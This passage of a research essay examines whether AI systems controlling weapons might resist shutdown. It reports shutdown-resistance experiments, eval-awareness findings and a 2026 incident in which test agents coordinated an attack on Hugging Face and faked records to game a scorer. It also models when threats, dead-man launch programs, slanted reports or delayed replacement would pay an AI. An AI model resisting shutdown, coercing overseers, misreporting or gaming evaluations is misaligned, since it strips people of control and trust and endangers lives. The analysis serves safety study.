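All the experiments so far used scenes written for the purpose. For *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues instead took records of AI agents partway through programming jobs, inserted an order to stop, and looked at what the agent did next. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The jobs came from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real software developers. They used six wordings of the order and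 ten points of interruption per job, for a total of 63,000 tests.

The agent could ask for a check of the order's digital signature before deciding. Without that check, a language model can't tell its operator's order from text that an attacker has slipped into a file.

With the check available, the seven models together failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without any way to check, about 300 times per model on each benchmark. Finally, they planted 32 fake stop orders per model in the data that the agents had to read. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

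| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a planted fake, no check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

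Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine orders to stop when it couldn't check them and none when it could, so a single rate would be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine orders either way, but it also obeyed most of the fakes. A custodian of missiles would need to obey genuine orders and reject fake ones, since an enemy could send an order to stop. The signature check gives it a way to do this, though Biyani and colleagues point out that cleverer forgeries than theirs might succeed.

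In 77% of the failures without a check, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed most of the resistance.

Doubts about authenticity don't explain every failure, since 61% of those on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another, it received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, along with an order to terminate, and took this as a reason to hurry. The most common reasons agents gave were unfinished work and doubts about the order. But on SWE-bench, agents gave no reason for more than half of their failures, and another AI model categorized the reasons, so the labels are only a rough guide to motive.

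Resistance also varied with the wording of the order. If agents were protecting themselves, an order to "terminate this instance" should have produced the most resistance. On Terminal-Bench it did, but only just, at 6.4% compared with 6.1% for an order that mentioned an emergency elsewhere. On SWE-chat, the highest rate, 2.7%, came from "Stop now, please", which doesn't mention termination. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the least resistance in all three sets. We would expect this if agents resisted in order to finish their tasks, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But that message also doesn't threaten the agent, so the result doesn't rule out self-preservation.

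The method also misses behavior that matters for custody, because it measures only what an agent does after the order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. They also gave the agents all of their goals, so the tests can't show how an agent would defend a goal it had picked up in training.

### Does the model know that it's a test?

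A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Salib reports that when Anthropic prompted models to consider whether their situation was real, they blackmailed, leaked and killed less often in the runs where they suspected a test. He concludes that they would be more likely to misbehave in the real world.

DeepMind's arithmetic test suggests that suspicion of an artificial situation can go along with more resistance to shutdown. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Failures were rarer when Gemini had been instructed to allow the shutdown, but it raised this possibility in 89% of them. Apparently, it treated getting around the shutdown as the real puzzle. A model that tries to please its testers will behave badly if it takes the test to be about ingenuity, even though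 it would behave well if it took the test to be about ethics.

Migliarini and colleagues told two Qwen models that they were being evaluated. The score of the model that reasons at length fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the other model's score barely changed. They read this as a sign that reasoning models adapt to tests. But the reasoning model's score had already varied by about 15 points between sets of runs in which it wasn't told, so the drop could easily be chance.

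To measure how obvious their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that a record came from a test. The benchmark records scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat records averaged 0.79 with the stop order included, and records of real use averaged 0.81, so these judges couldn't distinguish the SWE-chat tests from real work. If the seven models stopped only because they recognised a test, they should have resisted much more on SWE-chat. They resisted in 1.4% of those tests, which is between the rates on the two benchmarks. The comparison is rough, because the three sets used different software and the judges weren't the models under test, but it is mildly reassuring about programming agents.

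Evidence from shutdown tests is much weaker when applied to an AI in charge of weapons. Uuk and colleagues found no study that gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use, and they think such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly for the most dangerous behaviour. Threatening to shut down an AI that controls real missiles would be an irresponsible test, so a government would have to rely on simulations. A capable model might well recognise that a nuclear crisis was simulated.

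### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did serious unauthorised damage in the real world, and their own survival seems to have had little to do with it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

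Many of them had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

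Some agents acted against their own survival. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. "Recruiter" agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part, and some of those agents crashed or ended their runs as a result. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then took over much of the work. These agents treated individual running copies as expendable. They preserved the goal of getting a passing score and pursued it through whichever copy was best placed.

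This is better evidence about motive than most of the experiments, because nobody designed the situation to provoke the behaviour. METR had about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But it had to rely on AI systems, which it calls often unreliable, to read much of this material. The agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the records. OpenAI and METR hadn't agreed to investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

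Anthropic's experiments had already produced a smaller version of the same thing. In one, the company using the AI changed direction so that its aims conflicted with the AI's assigned goal, and an outsider asked the AI for confidential plans. Nobody threatened to replace the AI, and the researchers made clear that it would face no consequences for refusing. All 16 models leaked the plans in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others.

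A custodian could therefore break the rules even if it had no wish to survive. If its developers rewarded it for passing readiness exercises, it might learn to falsify the results, and commanders would believe that their missiles worked when they didn't.

The July incident doesn't show how the agents would have responded to an attempt to stop them. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process killed them, apparently without warning. When Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later, some decided to wait for their access to come back, and one posted a note telling the others that its credentials no longer worked.

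## How could a wish to survive make a custodian use or threaten to use its weapons?

An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to threaten its overseers if it expected them to switch it off, thought a threat would stop them, and cared about little else. Few AI systems could make a threat that worked, but a custodian of nuclear weapons might be able to. Even a much weaker wish to survive could lead a custodian to slant its reports or delay its replacement, and either would take far less power.

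### From the motive to the four failures

One route to *use without authority* is pre-emption. Suppose a custodian with the power to launch believes that a foreign enemy is about to attack. The enemy would aim at the silos and the bunker that controls them, so the custodian would be among the first targets. It might save itself by destroying the enemy's missiles on the ground, which gives it a reason to strike first, as General LeMay said in 1957 that he would. That reason disappears once the enemy has fired, because shooting back doesn't stop warheads already in the air. A wish to survive therefore gives a custodian a reason to strike first but no reason to retaliate, which is the reverse of what most governments want from a deterrent.

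The custodian might also expect its own government to attack it. Launching a missile would do little to stop a technician who was about to switch the custodian off, but threatening to launch one might. Making the threat would be a *refusal to give up control*, and carrying it out would be use without authority.

A custodian can also hold on to control without threatening anyone. It could stop accepting maintenance commands and say nothing about the missiles. Its overseers would know that it controlled the missiles but not what it would do if they forced their way in, and they would have to decide whether to try.

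*Failure to act on a valid order* is likely when the order endangers the custodian. A system that transmits launch orders might stop transmitting during an attack because its signals would reveal its position. A custodian might ignore an order to fire if it expected the enemy to retaliate against its bunker. It might also ignore an order to disable its warheads, since without them it could no longer threaten anyone who wanted to replace it.

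*Misreporting* requires the least power. Suppose an air force plans to replace its warning software in March. In February, the software starts rating ambiguous movements at an enemy base as more threatening, and commanders postpone the replacement until tensions ease. The software has stayed in use without any weapon being fired. But a president who reads inflated warnings for weeks might put bombers on alert, which the enemy would see.

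In the opinion piece *The Petrov guardrail*, Ramirez argues that a system trying to preserve strategic stability would probably avoid all-out nuclear war but might accept limited destabilisation. He offers no evidence about real systems, but the February example shows how this could happen. The software would try to avoid a war but would still benefit from a little more tension.

### Why Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to attack

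Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people and a capable AI with goals its owners don't share will by default end up in violent conflict. They reason that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to replace it for ordinary business reasons, and the law allows owners to delete their software. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. If it does, the government will probably take the owner's side, so the AI has a reason to fear the government too.

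They represent this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that keeps people from pursuing theirs. The humans' payoff comes first in each box:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
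| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is people's *dominant strategy*. The payoffs are symmetrical, so it is also the AI's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

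Only the order of the numbers matters, and it depends on several assumptions. A successful attacker takes over resources that the other side would have used. Fighting destroys some of those resources, and more if both sides attack. Attacking is also better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein don't expect either side to stop at a limited attack. An AI that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many other people, so it would have a reason to disempower all of them permanently.

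Their model covers AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose the fight. They consider present systems too weak to qualify, because people can turn them off instantly. Custody of weapons could change that without making an AI more intelligent. An AI that would frighten nobody in an office job might be able to resist its overseers if it controlled their missiles.

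### Schelling's burglar

People can also end up fighting when both sides would prefer peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied how this could happen between nuclear powers. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that *he* is about to.

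Schelling gives each player these payoffs:

| | The other attacks | The other holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You attack** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **You hold back** | −0.5 | 1 |

In this game, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, a player who is sure that the other will hold back does best by holding back too, and only fear of being attacked gives it a reason to attack. If *P* is the chance that the other attacks, holding back is worth 1 − 1.5*P* on average and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5*P*, so holding back is better as long as *P* is below 0.5. At *P* = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. At *P* = 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1.

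Schelling asked whether two players' fears of each other could turn a small chance of attack into a large one. He found that they don't if both players are calm and both know how likely the other is to attack for no good reason. If that chance is already high enough to make one of them attack, both do. Otherwise, each player's worry that the other is afraid doesn't make an attack more likely.

Each side's fear can increase the other's if they are nervous or rely on imperfect warning systems. Setting a warning system to miss fewer real attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms. A frightened country will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

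A custodian and its overseers could get into the same spiral. A custodian that feared shutdown would look for signs of it, such as an unscheduled visit or a broken communications link, and the greater its fear, the less evidence it would need. It might mistake routine maintenance for an attack. Its overseers, watching for signs of rebellion, might mistake a software fault for defiance and send in technicians, whose unscheduled visit could look to the custodian like the start of a shutdown.

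*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a similar game for people and an AI. People choose whether to trust the AI or pre-empt it, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace and conflict are both stable if the AI wouldn't gain from a confrontation, but only conflict is stable if it would. The paper notes that expecting an imminent human attack would make confrontation more attractive to the AI, so mistrust could make peace unstable.

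### Which game fits a custodian?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and theirs fits a nuclear custodian badly in one respect. Their AI gets 5,000 from a successful attack because it takes over what people owned. A custodian in a bunker has missiles but no workers or soldiers to seize anything, and it depends on people to keep its power on. A nuclear strike would probably leave it worse off than if it had kept the peace. If we cut its payoff for a successful attack from 5,000 to 500, attacking is no longer its dominant strategy, and it would leave people alone if they left it alone.

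That change isn't enough to bring peace, because people still do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. The AI can work this out, and its best reply to an attack is still to attack, which gets it 1,000 instead of 0.

Overseers could have such an incentive even if they had nothing against the custodian. Suppose switching it off by surprise is almost as good for them as peace, worth 0.95 on Schelling's scale, while letting it attack first would be a disaster, worth −10. If both sides attacking is still worth 0, they should switch it off once they think the chance that it will attack is more than about 0.5%. A custodian that understood this would know that even a slight suspicion might lead them to switch it off.

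If the overseers could reliably switch the custodian off by surprise, its wish to survive wouldn't be dangerous, because it would be gone before it could act. The wish becomes dangerous when a surprise shutdown might fail, because the overseers then have to choose between leaving a flawed custodian in place and risking a nuclear launch, and they might well choose to leave it. This is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Both would rather swerve than crash, so each tries to convince the other that he won't swerve.

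Schelling's game seems to best describe the years when nobody plans to replace the custodian and the main risk is misunderstanding. After the government has decided to replace it, chicken fits better. But in chicken both players must have something to lose in a crash. A custodian that cared only about its own survival would lose everything by giving in, so it would have no reason to swerve.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a theory of war as failed bargaining to explain why people and AIs might fight instead of making a deal. War is wasteful, so there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Goldstein thinks both problems would be especially bad between people and AIs, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and the balance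 of power would keep shifting.

A custodian would have good reason to doubt a promise never to switch it off. The president who made the promise would leave office, and a better system would become available. People who couldn't tell what the custodian wanted would also have little reason to trust its promise to behave. Goldstein adds that AIs may have no cities or civilians, so if a conflict began, the two sides would lack obvious limits that both could keep to.

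### When would a threat pay?

A simple model illustrates how much difference custody could make. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from any of the works above. Staying in operation is worth 100 to the custodian. If it does nothing, its overseers will shut it down with probability *p*, and it will get 0. If it threatens them, it will stay in operation with probability *q* and otherwise get 0.

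Doing nothing is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*), and a threat is worth 100 × *q*. A threat is worth more than doing nothing if *p* is greater than 1 − *q*.

| | *q* | Value of doing nothing if *p* = 0.5 | Value of a threat | A threat pays if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without weapons | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | *p* is above 0.95 |
| Custodian | 0.6 | 50 | 60 | *p* is above 0.4 |
| Custodian whose successor would achieve 80 | 0.6 | 90 | 60 | Never |

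An AI without weapons has to be almost certain that it will be shut down before a threat is worth making, but a custodian with the same wish to survive might make one even if it thought the chance of shutdown was below 50%.

The last row is for a custodian that cares about its goal and not about itself. If a successor would achieve 80 of the 100, doing nothing is worth 100 − 20*p*, which is at least 80, while a threat is worth 60. But this assumes that a failed threat leaves nothing for the successor to achieve, for example because it ends in a nuclear war. If the government refused the custodian's demand, and the custodian didn't carry out its threat and was replaced anyway, making the threat would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. That would be better than doing nothing whenever *p* was above 0.4, as before. But the custodian could gain at most 12 instead of 60, so a modest objection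 to making threats would be enough to stop it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment can't deter an AI in their game, because the AI already expects people to destroy it if they can. In this model, the custodian expects that only when *p* is close to 1. At *p* = 0.1, a custodian that made a threat would be giving up 90 to get 60. A government that rarely shut down a well-behaved custodian would therefore have something to take away as punishment. The closer the custodian thought it was to replacement, the less that punishment would deter it.

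Whether a custodian would make a threat immediately depends partly on whether it expects notice of a shutdown. In the earlier example of a 20-year duty with an 88% chance of shutdown, a custodian that expected notice could wait and make its threat only if it had to. Waiting would be worth 12 + 0.88 × 60, or about 65, slightly more than the 60 it would get from a threat on the first day. If it expected no notice, waiting would be worth only 12.

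If the overseers plan a surprise shutdown, the custodian has a reason to threaten them early, but if they announce the shutdown, it has time to threaten them before it happens. Schelling noticed that a player can sometimes gain by making his own surprise attacks harder, or even by paying to improve the other side's alarm, because a less frightened opponent is less likely to strike. This doesn't help the overseers much, because they must be able to remove the custodian, while Schelling's advice suits two countries that both intend to stay where they are. The overseers would do better to reduce *q*, for example by making every launch depend on a key that a person holds.

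### Could a machine make a believable threat?

In the model, custody matters only because it raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.6, and the higher figure may be much too high. Schelling explains that someone who makes a threat usually doesn't want to carry it out, and has no reason to once it has failed. A custodian would have an even more basic problem, because it can't launch anything after someone has switched it off. It would have to fire while technicians were still shutting it down, or arrange for something else to fire when it went silent.

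Schelling describes a man who visibly carries explosives that will certainly go off if anyone attacks him. He may be safer if he has no control over the explosives, because then nobody can hope that he will change his mind. A custodian could similarly set up a program to launch the missiles if the custodian's signal stopped. This would be like Perimeter without the crew in the bunker. To deter anyone, though, the custodian would have to tell its overseers about the program, and then their engineers could look for it and disable it.

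AI might make such commitments easier. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the ability to make credible commitments among what machine intelligence could change. A person can't prove that he will carry out a threat, but a program could in principle show people code that forces it to do so. The overseers would still have to trust that it was running this code, which is the problem Lin describes for arms inspectors. A custodian imitating a rogue computer from fiction might be more convincing, since people could believe that it would launch even when launching made no sense.

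The custodian also needn't threaten to start a full nuclear war. Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into small ones, because people are more likely to believe them and the first few can serve as demonstrations. Colossus does this in the film when it detonates two warheads. Chemical weapons may suit this approach better than nuclear ones, because releasing nerve agent from one container at a depot is a small enough act for people to believe the custodian would do it. Schelling also describes threats that leave something to chance, in which a country creates a risk of disaster that it doesn't fully control. A custodian could keep its missiles on high alert until the technicians left, and the overseers might give in because of the risk of an accident.

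The overseers could use Schelling's methods too. The best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. Another defence is to be unreachable, so the government could send in technicians who have no radio and no authority to stop. But this works only if the custodian knows the technicians can't be called off before it commits itself to a threat. If it has already started a program that will launch the weapons when it goes silent, technicians who can't hear its warning would trigger the launch by shutting it down.

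Finally, a threat has to work more than once. Overseers who had given in once would know that the custodian was dangerous and would look for another way to remove it. If it had to confront them once a year and won 90% of the time, its chance of lasting five years would be 59%. A *q* of 0.6 is therefore quite demanding if it means the chance of lasting safety rather than of winning a single confrontation.

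### Quieter ways to survive

The custodian has only two options in the model, but in practice it would usually have safer ones. It could argue against being shut down, ask for more tests of its replacement, or slant its reports. If these fail, the overseers just go ahead with the shutdown, whereas a failed threat might start a war.

Suppose these quieter methods would halve the chance of shutdown. At *p* = 0.7, doing nothing is worth 30, a threat 60 and the quieter methods 65. A threat becomes the best option only when *p* is above 0.8, compared with 0.4 before. So a custodian that reasoned well would probably begin with delay and misreporting, and threaten its overseers only when those had failed and shutdown was close.

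This makes a nuclear threat less likely, but it makes the other failures more likely. It also means the first signs of trouble might look like diligence. A custodian that requests another month of tests on its successor could be protecting itself or could have found a real fault. Commanders couldn't tell which from the request alone, so they would need someone else to test the successor. They would also need to do it early, because if the custodian delayed its replacement for years, nobody else would have recent experience of its job, and it would be harder to remove.

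### How strong would the motive have to be?

The custodian described so far cares only about staying in operation or achieving its goal. Real developers would also try to give it moral values, and these could easily outweigh its motive to survive. Suppose that a threat has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a launch, and that the custodian values its own survival at 100 and avoiding an unauthorised launch at ten times that, or 1,000. The threat then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is the most the custodian could gain from it. It would therefore have no reason to make the threat, however certain it was of being switched off.

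Most people would want a custodian to value a city far more than ten times as much as its own continued operation. Developers can probably at least influence such priorities, since training stopped Anthropic's models from blackmailing anyone in tests. But a nuclear custodian can't have a simple rule against mass killing, because its job may require it to launch on a valid order, so it would need a rule against launching without authority. A custodian that wanted to survive would then have a reason to persuade itself that the people trying to switch it off were impostors, or that their order was invalid.

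Moral training might also stop a custodian from threatening anyone but not from slanting its reports. Calling an ambiguous radar track "probably hostile" instead of "possibly hostile" is a much smaller wrong than threatening a city, and a custodian that had convinced itself it was being cautious might not see it as wrong at all. A custodian trained to refuse to lie outright might still do this, because the track really would be ambiguous.

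A weak inclination to survive would almost never lead to a launch or a threat, because nearly anything else the custodian cared about would outweigh it, just as one clear instruction ended the resistance in DeepMind's shutdown tests. But it can still decide close calls, like the choice between an installed system and a slightly better successor in the tests by Migliarini and colleagues. A warning filter makes close calls all day, and if each were slightly biased towards keeping the filter in service, its commanders might never see a clearly false report.

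## Could a wish to survive make a custodian more careful?

A wish to survive could make a custodian more careful, because it would have something to lose in a nuclear war and an enemy could deter it by threatening what it wants to keep. But this restraint weakens if the custodian has copies elsewhere or expects to be switched off anyway, and it does little to stop the custodian from making threats. It also makes the custodian less likely to retaliate, and most governments would want it mainly for retaliation.

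### Having something to lose

*The danger of AI in war*, an essay in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that the danger comes from a machine's indifference to its own survival. People want to live, so they have a reason to negotiate before a war destroys them. An AI without that wish would weigh the risks and rewards of war very differently. The essay's evidence is a set of wargames in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more likely than people to escalate a conflict, even to nuclear war.

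AI models do escalate in such games. In *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a newer study from King's College London, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. But indifference to survival is a doubtful explanation, because human players are in no danger in a wargame either, yet they escalate less. The essay also assumes that AI systems lack a survival motive, but some models in shutdown tests have behaved as if they had one.

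The reasoning about deterrence doesn't depend on the wargames, though. Suppose a custodian would gain 10 from a launch, on whatever scale it uses to compare outcomes, and the enemy would retaliate with probability 0.8. If the custodian would lose *L* from retaliation, the expected value of launching is 10 − 0.8*L*.

| Custodian | *L* | Value of launching | Does it launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
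| Wants to survive, and has no copies | 100 | −70 | No |
| Cares about nothing that retaliation would destroy | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Wants to survive, and has copies in safe places | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Wants to survive, has no copies, and is 90% sure that it will soon be switched off anyway | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Doesn't care about itself, but values the people whom retaliation would kill | 100 | −70 | No |

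A custodian launches if *L* is below 12.5. The one in the top row is quite easy to deter, since even an 11% chance of retaliation would stop it. The one with safe copies would launch even if retaliation were certain.

Whether copies make this difference depends on what the custodian wants to preserve. A backup in another country would protect its weights but not its running copy. An air force would normally keep backups so that one enemy missile couldn't destroy the only copy of its custodian, but those backups could make the custodian harder to deter.

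If a government kept the only copy of the AI in the bunker that an enemy would hit first, the AI would have a lot to lose in a war. But it would also have more reason to resist being replaced, and the enemy would have a more tempting target.

A custodian that expects to be switched off is a particular problem because its restraint disappears at a predictable time. A government might watch a custodian behave cautiously for 15 years, announce a successor, and find that the threat of retaliation no longer deterred the custodian. In the example, this happens once the custodian puts its chance of being switched off above 87.5%.

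The bottom row is the main reason not to count on a survival motive. Deterrence works only on a decision-maker with something to lose, but that doesn't have to be its own existence. Most people would refuse to start a nuclear war even if they expected to survive it in a shelter. Developers would presumably try to give a custodian the same concern for other people, and if they succeeded, its wish to survive would add little. The wish would be useful mainly as a backup if this moral training failed, but that is also when the custodian would be most likely to threaten its overseers, so the wish could do more harm than good.

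### Conditions for deterring a machine

The calculation assumes that the custodian knows the odds and that its enemy knows what the custodian values. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, deterrence requires both sides to be rational enough for threats to influence them. The side making the threat must also seem able and willing to carry it out, and the other side must receive and understand both the threat and an assurance that nothing will happen if it complies.

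An AI custodian could fall short on all three. If its survival motive is imitated, it might respond to a threat phrased one way and ignore the same threat phrased another way.

An enemy would also have trouble knowing what to threaten. American and Soviet planners spent decades working out what the other side's leaders cared about, and could at least assume that they cared about their own lives and power. An enemy facing an AI would have to guess whether the AI valued its running copy, its weights or its goals, and where any backups were. If the enemy guessed wrong, it might aim its missiles at cities the AI didn't care about, endangering the people there without deterring the AI.

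Communication is easier to arrange, but a government would have to provide it. A foreign leader can telephone a president during a crisis, while a custodian connected only to radars and satellites would have to infer the enemy's intentions from what it detected. The government might hesitate to let the custodian talk to an enemy who could manipulate it.

Even when these conditions hold, having something to lose doesn't guarantee caution. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes that rational leaders can start wars they expect to lose if they fear what the other side will do later. A custodian that expected its enemy to have far better weapons in five years might think its best chance of survival was to fight now.

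The article's main conclusion is that existing theories of deterrence don't apply in the age of AI. That seems too strong, particularly since the article also describes the discussion as largely speculative. The basic idea of deterrence is to make an act do more harm than good to whoever commits it, and this applies to anything that weighs harms against benefits, including a machine. States put the idea into practice using detailed knowledge of human fears and habits, and that knowledge may no longer apply.

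### Depending on people

Besides retaliation, a custodian might fear losing the electricity and spare parts it needs, which people supply. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has published an argument that an advanced AI would probably doom itself by killing everyone. The argument is a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with such an AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

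In that case, the power would soon go off. People run the power stations, and other people make replacements for the countless parts that break. The specialised chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

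A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident in its skills without testing them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the engineers to keep working until it had learned their jobs, but it would need the cooperation of many people in different countries, which is harder than winning over a small group.

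The AI might also not care whether it doomed itself. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual argument that it would try to seize the world's resources assumes such goals. This answer works less well for a custodian, which could have reason to launch for even a small gain, if that gain outweighed what it would lose, without any plan to seize the world. AI Impacts also concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, so an intelligent agent can knowingly destroy itself along with others.

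A reader objected that the argument overstates the difficulties because it doesn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, if a custodian ran on one set of chips that lasted five years, ten spare sets in a storeroom could keep it going for another fifty, if they didn't deteriorate on the shelf. This wouldn't be enough for an AI that wanted to run the world's data centres, but a custodian might need only one room of computers.

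A nuclear custodian has to work after an attack has destroyed the power grid, so military designers might equip its bunker with its own generators, fuel and spare parts. The better the custodian can survive an attack, the less it depends on the people outside, and the less reason its wish to survive gives it for restraint.

Dependence on people restrains a custodian much more when it expects to keep running for a long time than when it expects to be shut down soon. Suppose its bunker has enough fuel for six months. If it expected to run for another 30 years, it would lose nearly all of that time in a war that killed its suppliers. If it expected technicians to switch it off tomorrow, it would gain six months. The threat of retaliation also restrains a secure custodian much more than one facing shutdown.

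### RAND's four requirements

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. He described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in May 2025. The team hypothesised that no scenario would show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

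The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things to do it:

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to be able to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

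An AI that lacked any of these would fail. AI Impacts infers that an AI that can't keep itself running without people has a reason not to try to kill them all, while Vermeer infers only that it wouldn't succeed. It might still try if it misjudged its own abilities or didn't care about the future.

A custodian of nuclear weapons would already have part of the second item, because it would control one country's missiles. It could do terrible damage without the other three. Vermeer's team deliberately counted only complete extinction, so its reassuring results about the survival of the species don't extend to individual cities.

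### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons compared

Vermeer's team didn't think an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and the fallout and the cold after the war would probably leave survivors. Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But an AI might be able to kill nearly everyone by combining several pathogens, if it could also reach the communities that isolated themselves.

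For a custodian that wants to survive, the number of deaths matters less than whether its machines would still work and whether anyone would be left to repair them. The three kinds of weapon differ a good deal in how they would affect the machines and the people who could repair them.

| Weapon | Machines the custodian needs | People who maintain them | Effect of automating maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
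| Nuclear, in a large war | Wrecked over wide areas | Many dead, and the rest trying to stay alive | Small, because the war would wreck the robots too |
| Biological, in a severe pandemic | Intact | Dead, ill or in hiding | Large, because the machines could carry on alone |
| Chemical, released from one depot | Intact | Dead nearby, alive elsewhere | Small, because the custodian had little to lose before |

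Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous to the custodian. Besides causing blast and fire, they can produce a pulse of energy, when exploded at high altitude, that damages power grids and electronics over a huge area. An American test above the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, more than a thousand kilometres away. A custodian in a shielded bunker might survive the pulse, but it would probably lose the factories that made its spare parts.

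A person who releases a contagious disease may catch it or pass it on to his family. A pathogen can't infect a computer, so an AI that controlled a laboratory would be in danger only if the disease kept power station staff from working. At present that is a serious danger, but if robots could do the work, the AI could release the pathogen without endangering itself.

This change would probably come late and suddenly. If robots could do 99 of the 100 essential jobs in making a chip, the factory would still stop without the people who did the last one. An AI would therefore remain nearly as dependent on people, apart from what it could stockpile, until the last few jobs were automated. It could also think it no longer needed people when it still did.

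Retaliation is also less likely after a biological attack. Radar and satellites can show within minutes where a missile came from, but investigators may never prove who caused an outbreak. If the chance of retaliation in the earlier example fell from 0.8 to 0.05, even the custodian with 100 to lose would gain from attacking, since 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. So a wish to survive is more likely to restrain a custodian of missiles than a custodian of a pathogen.

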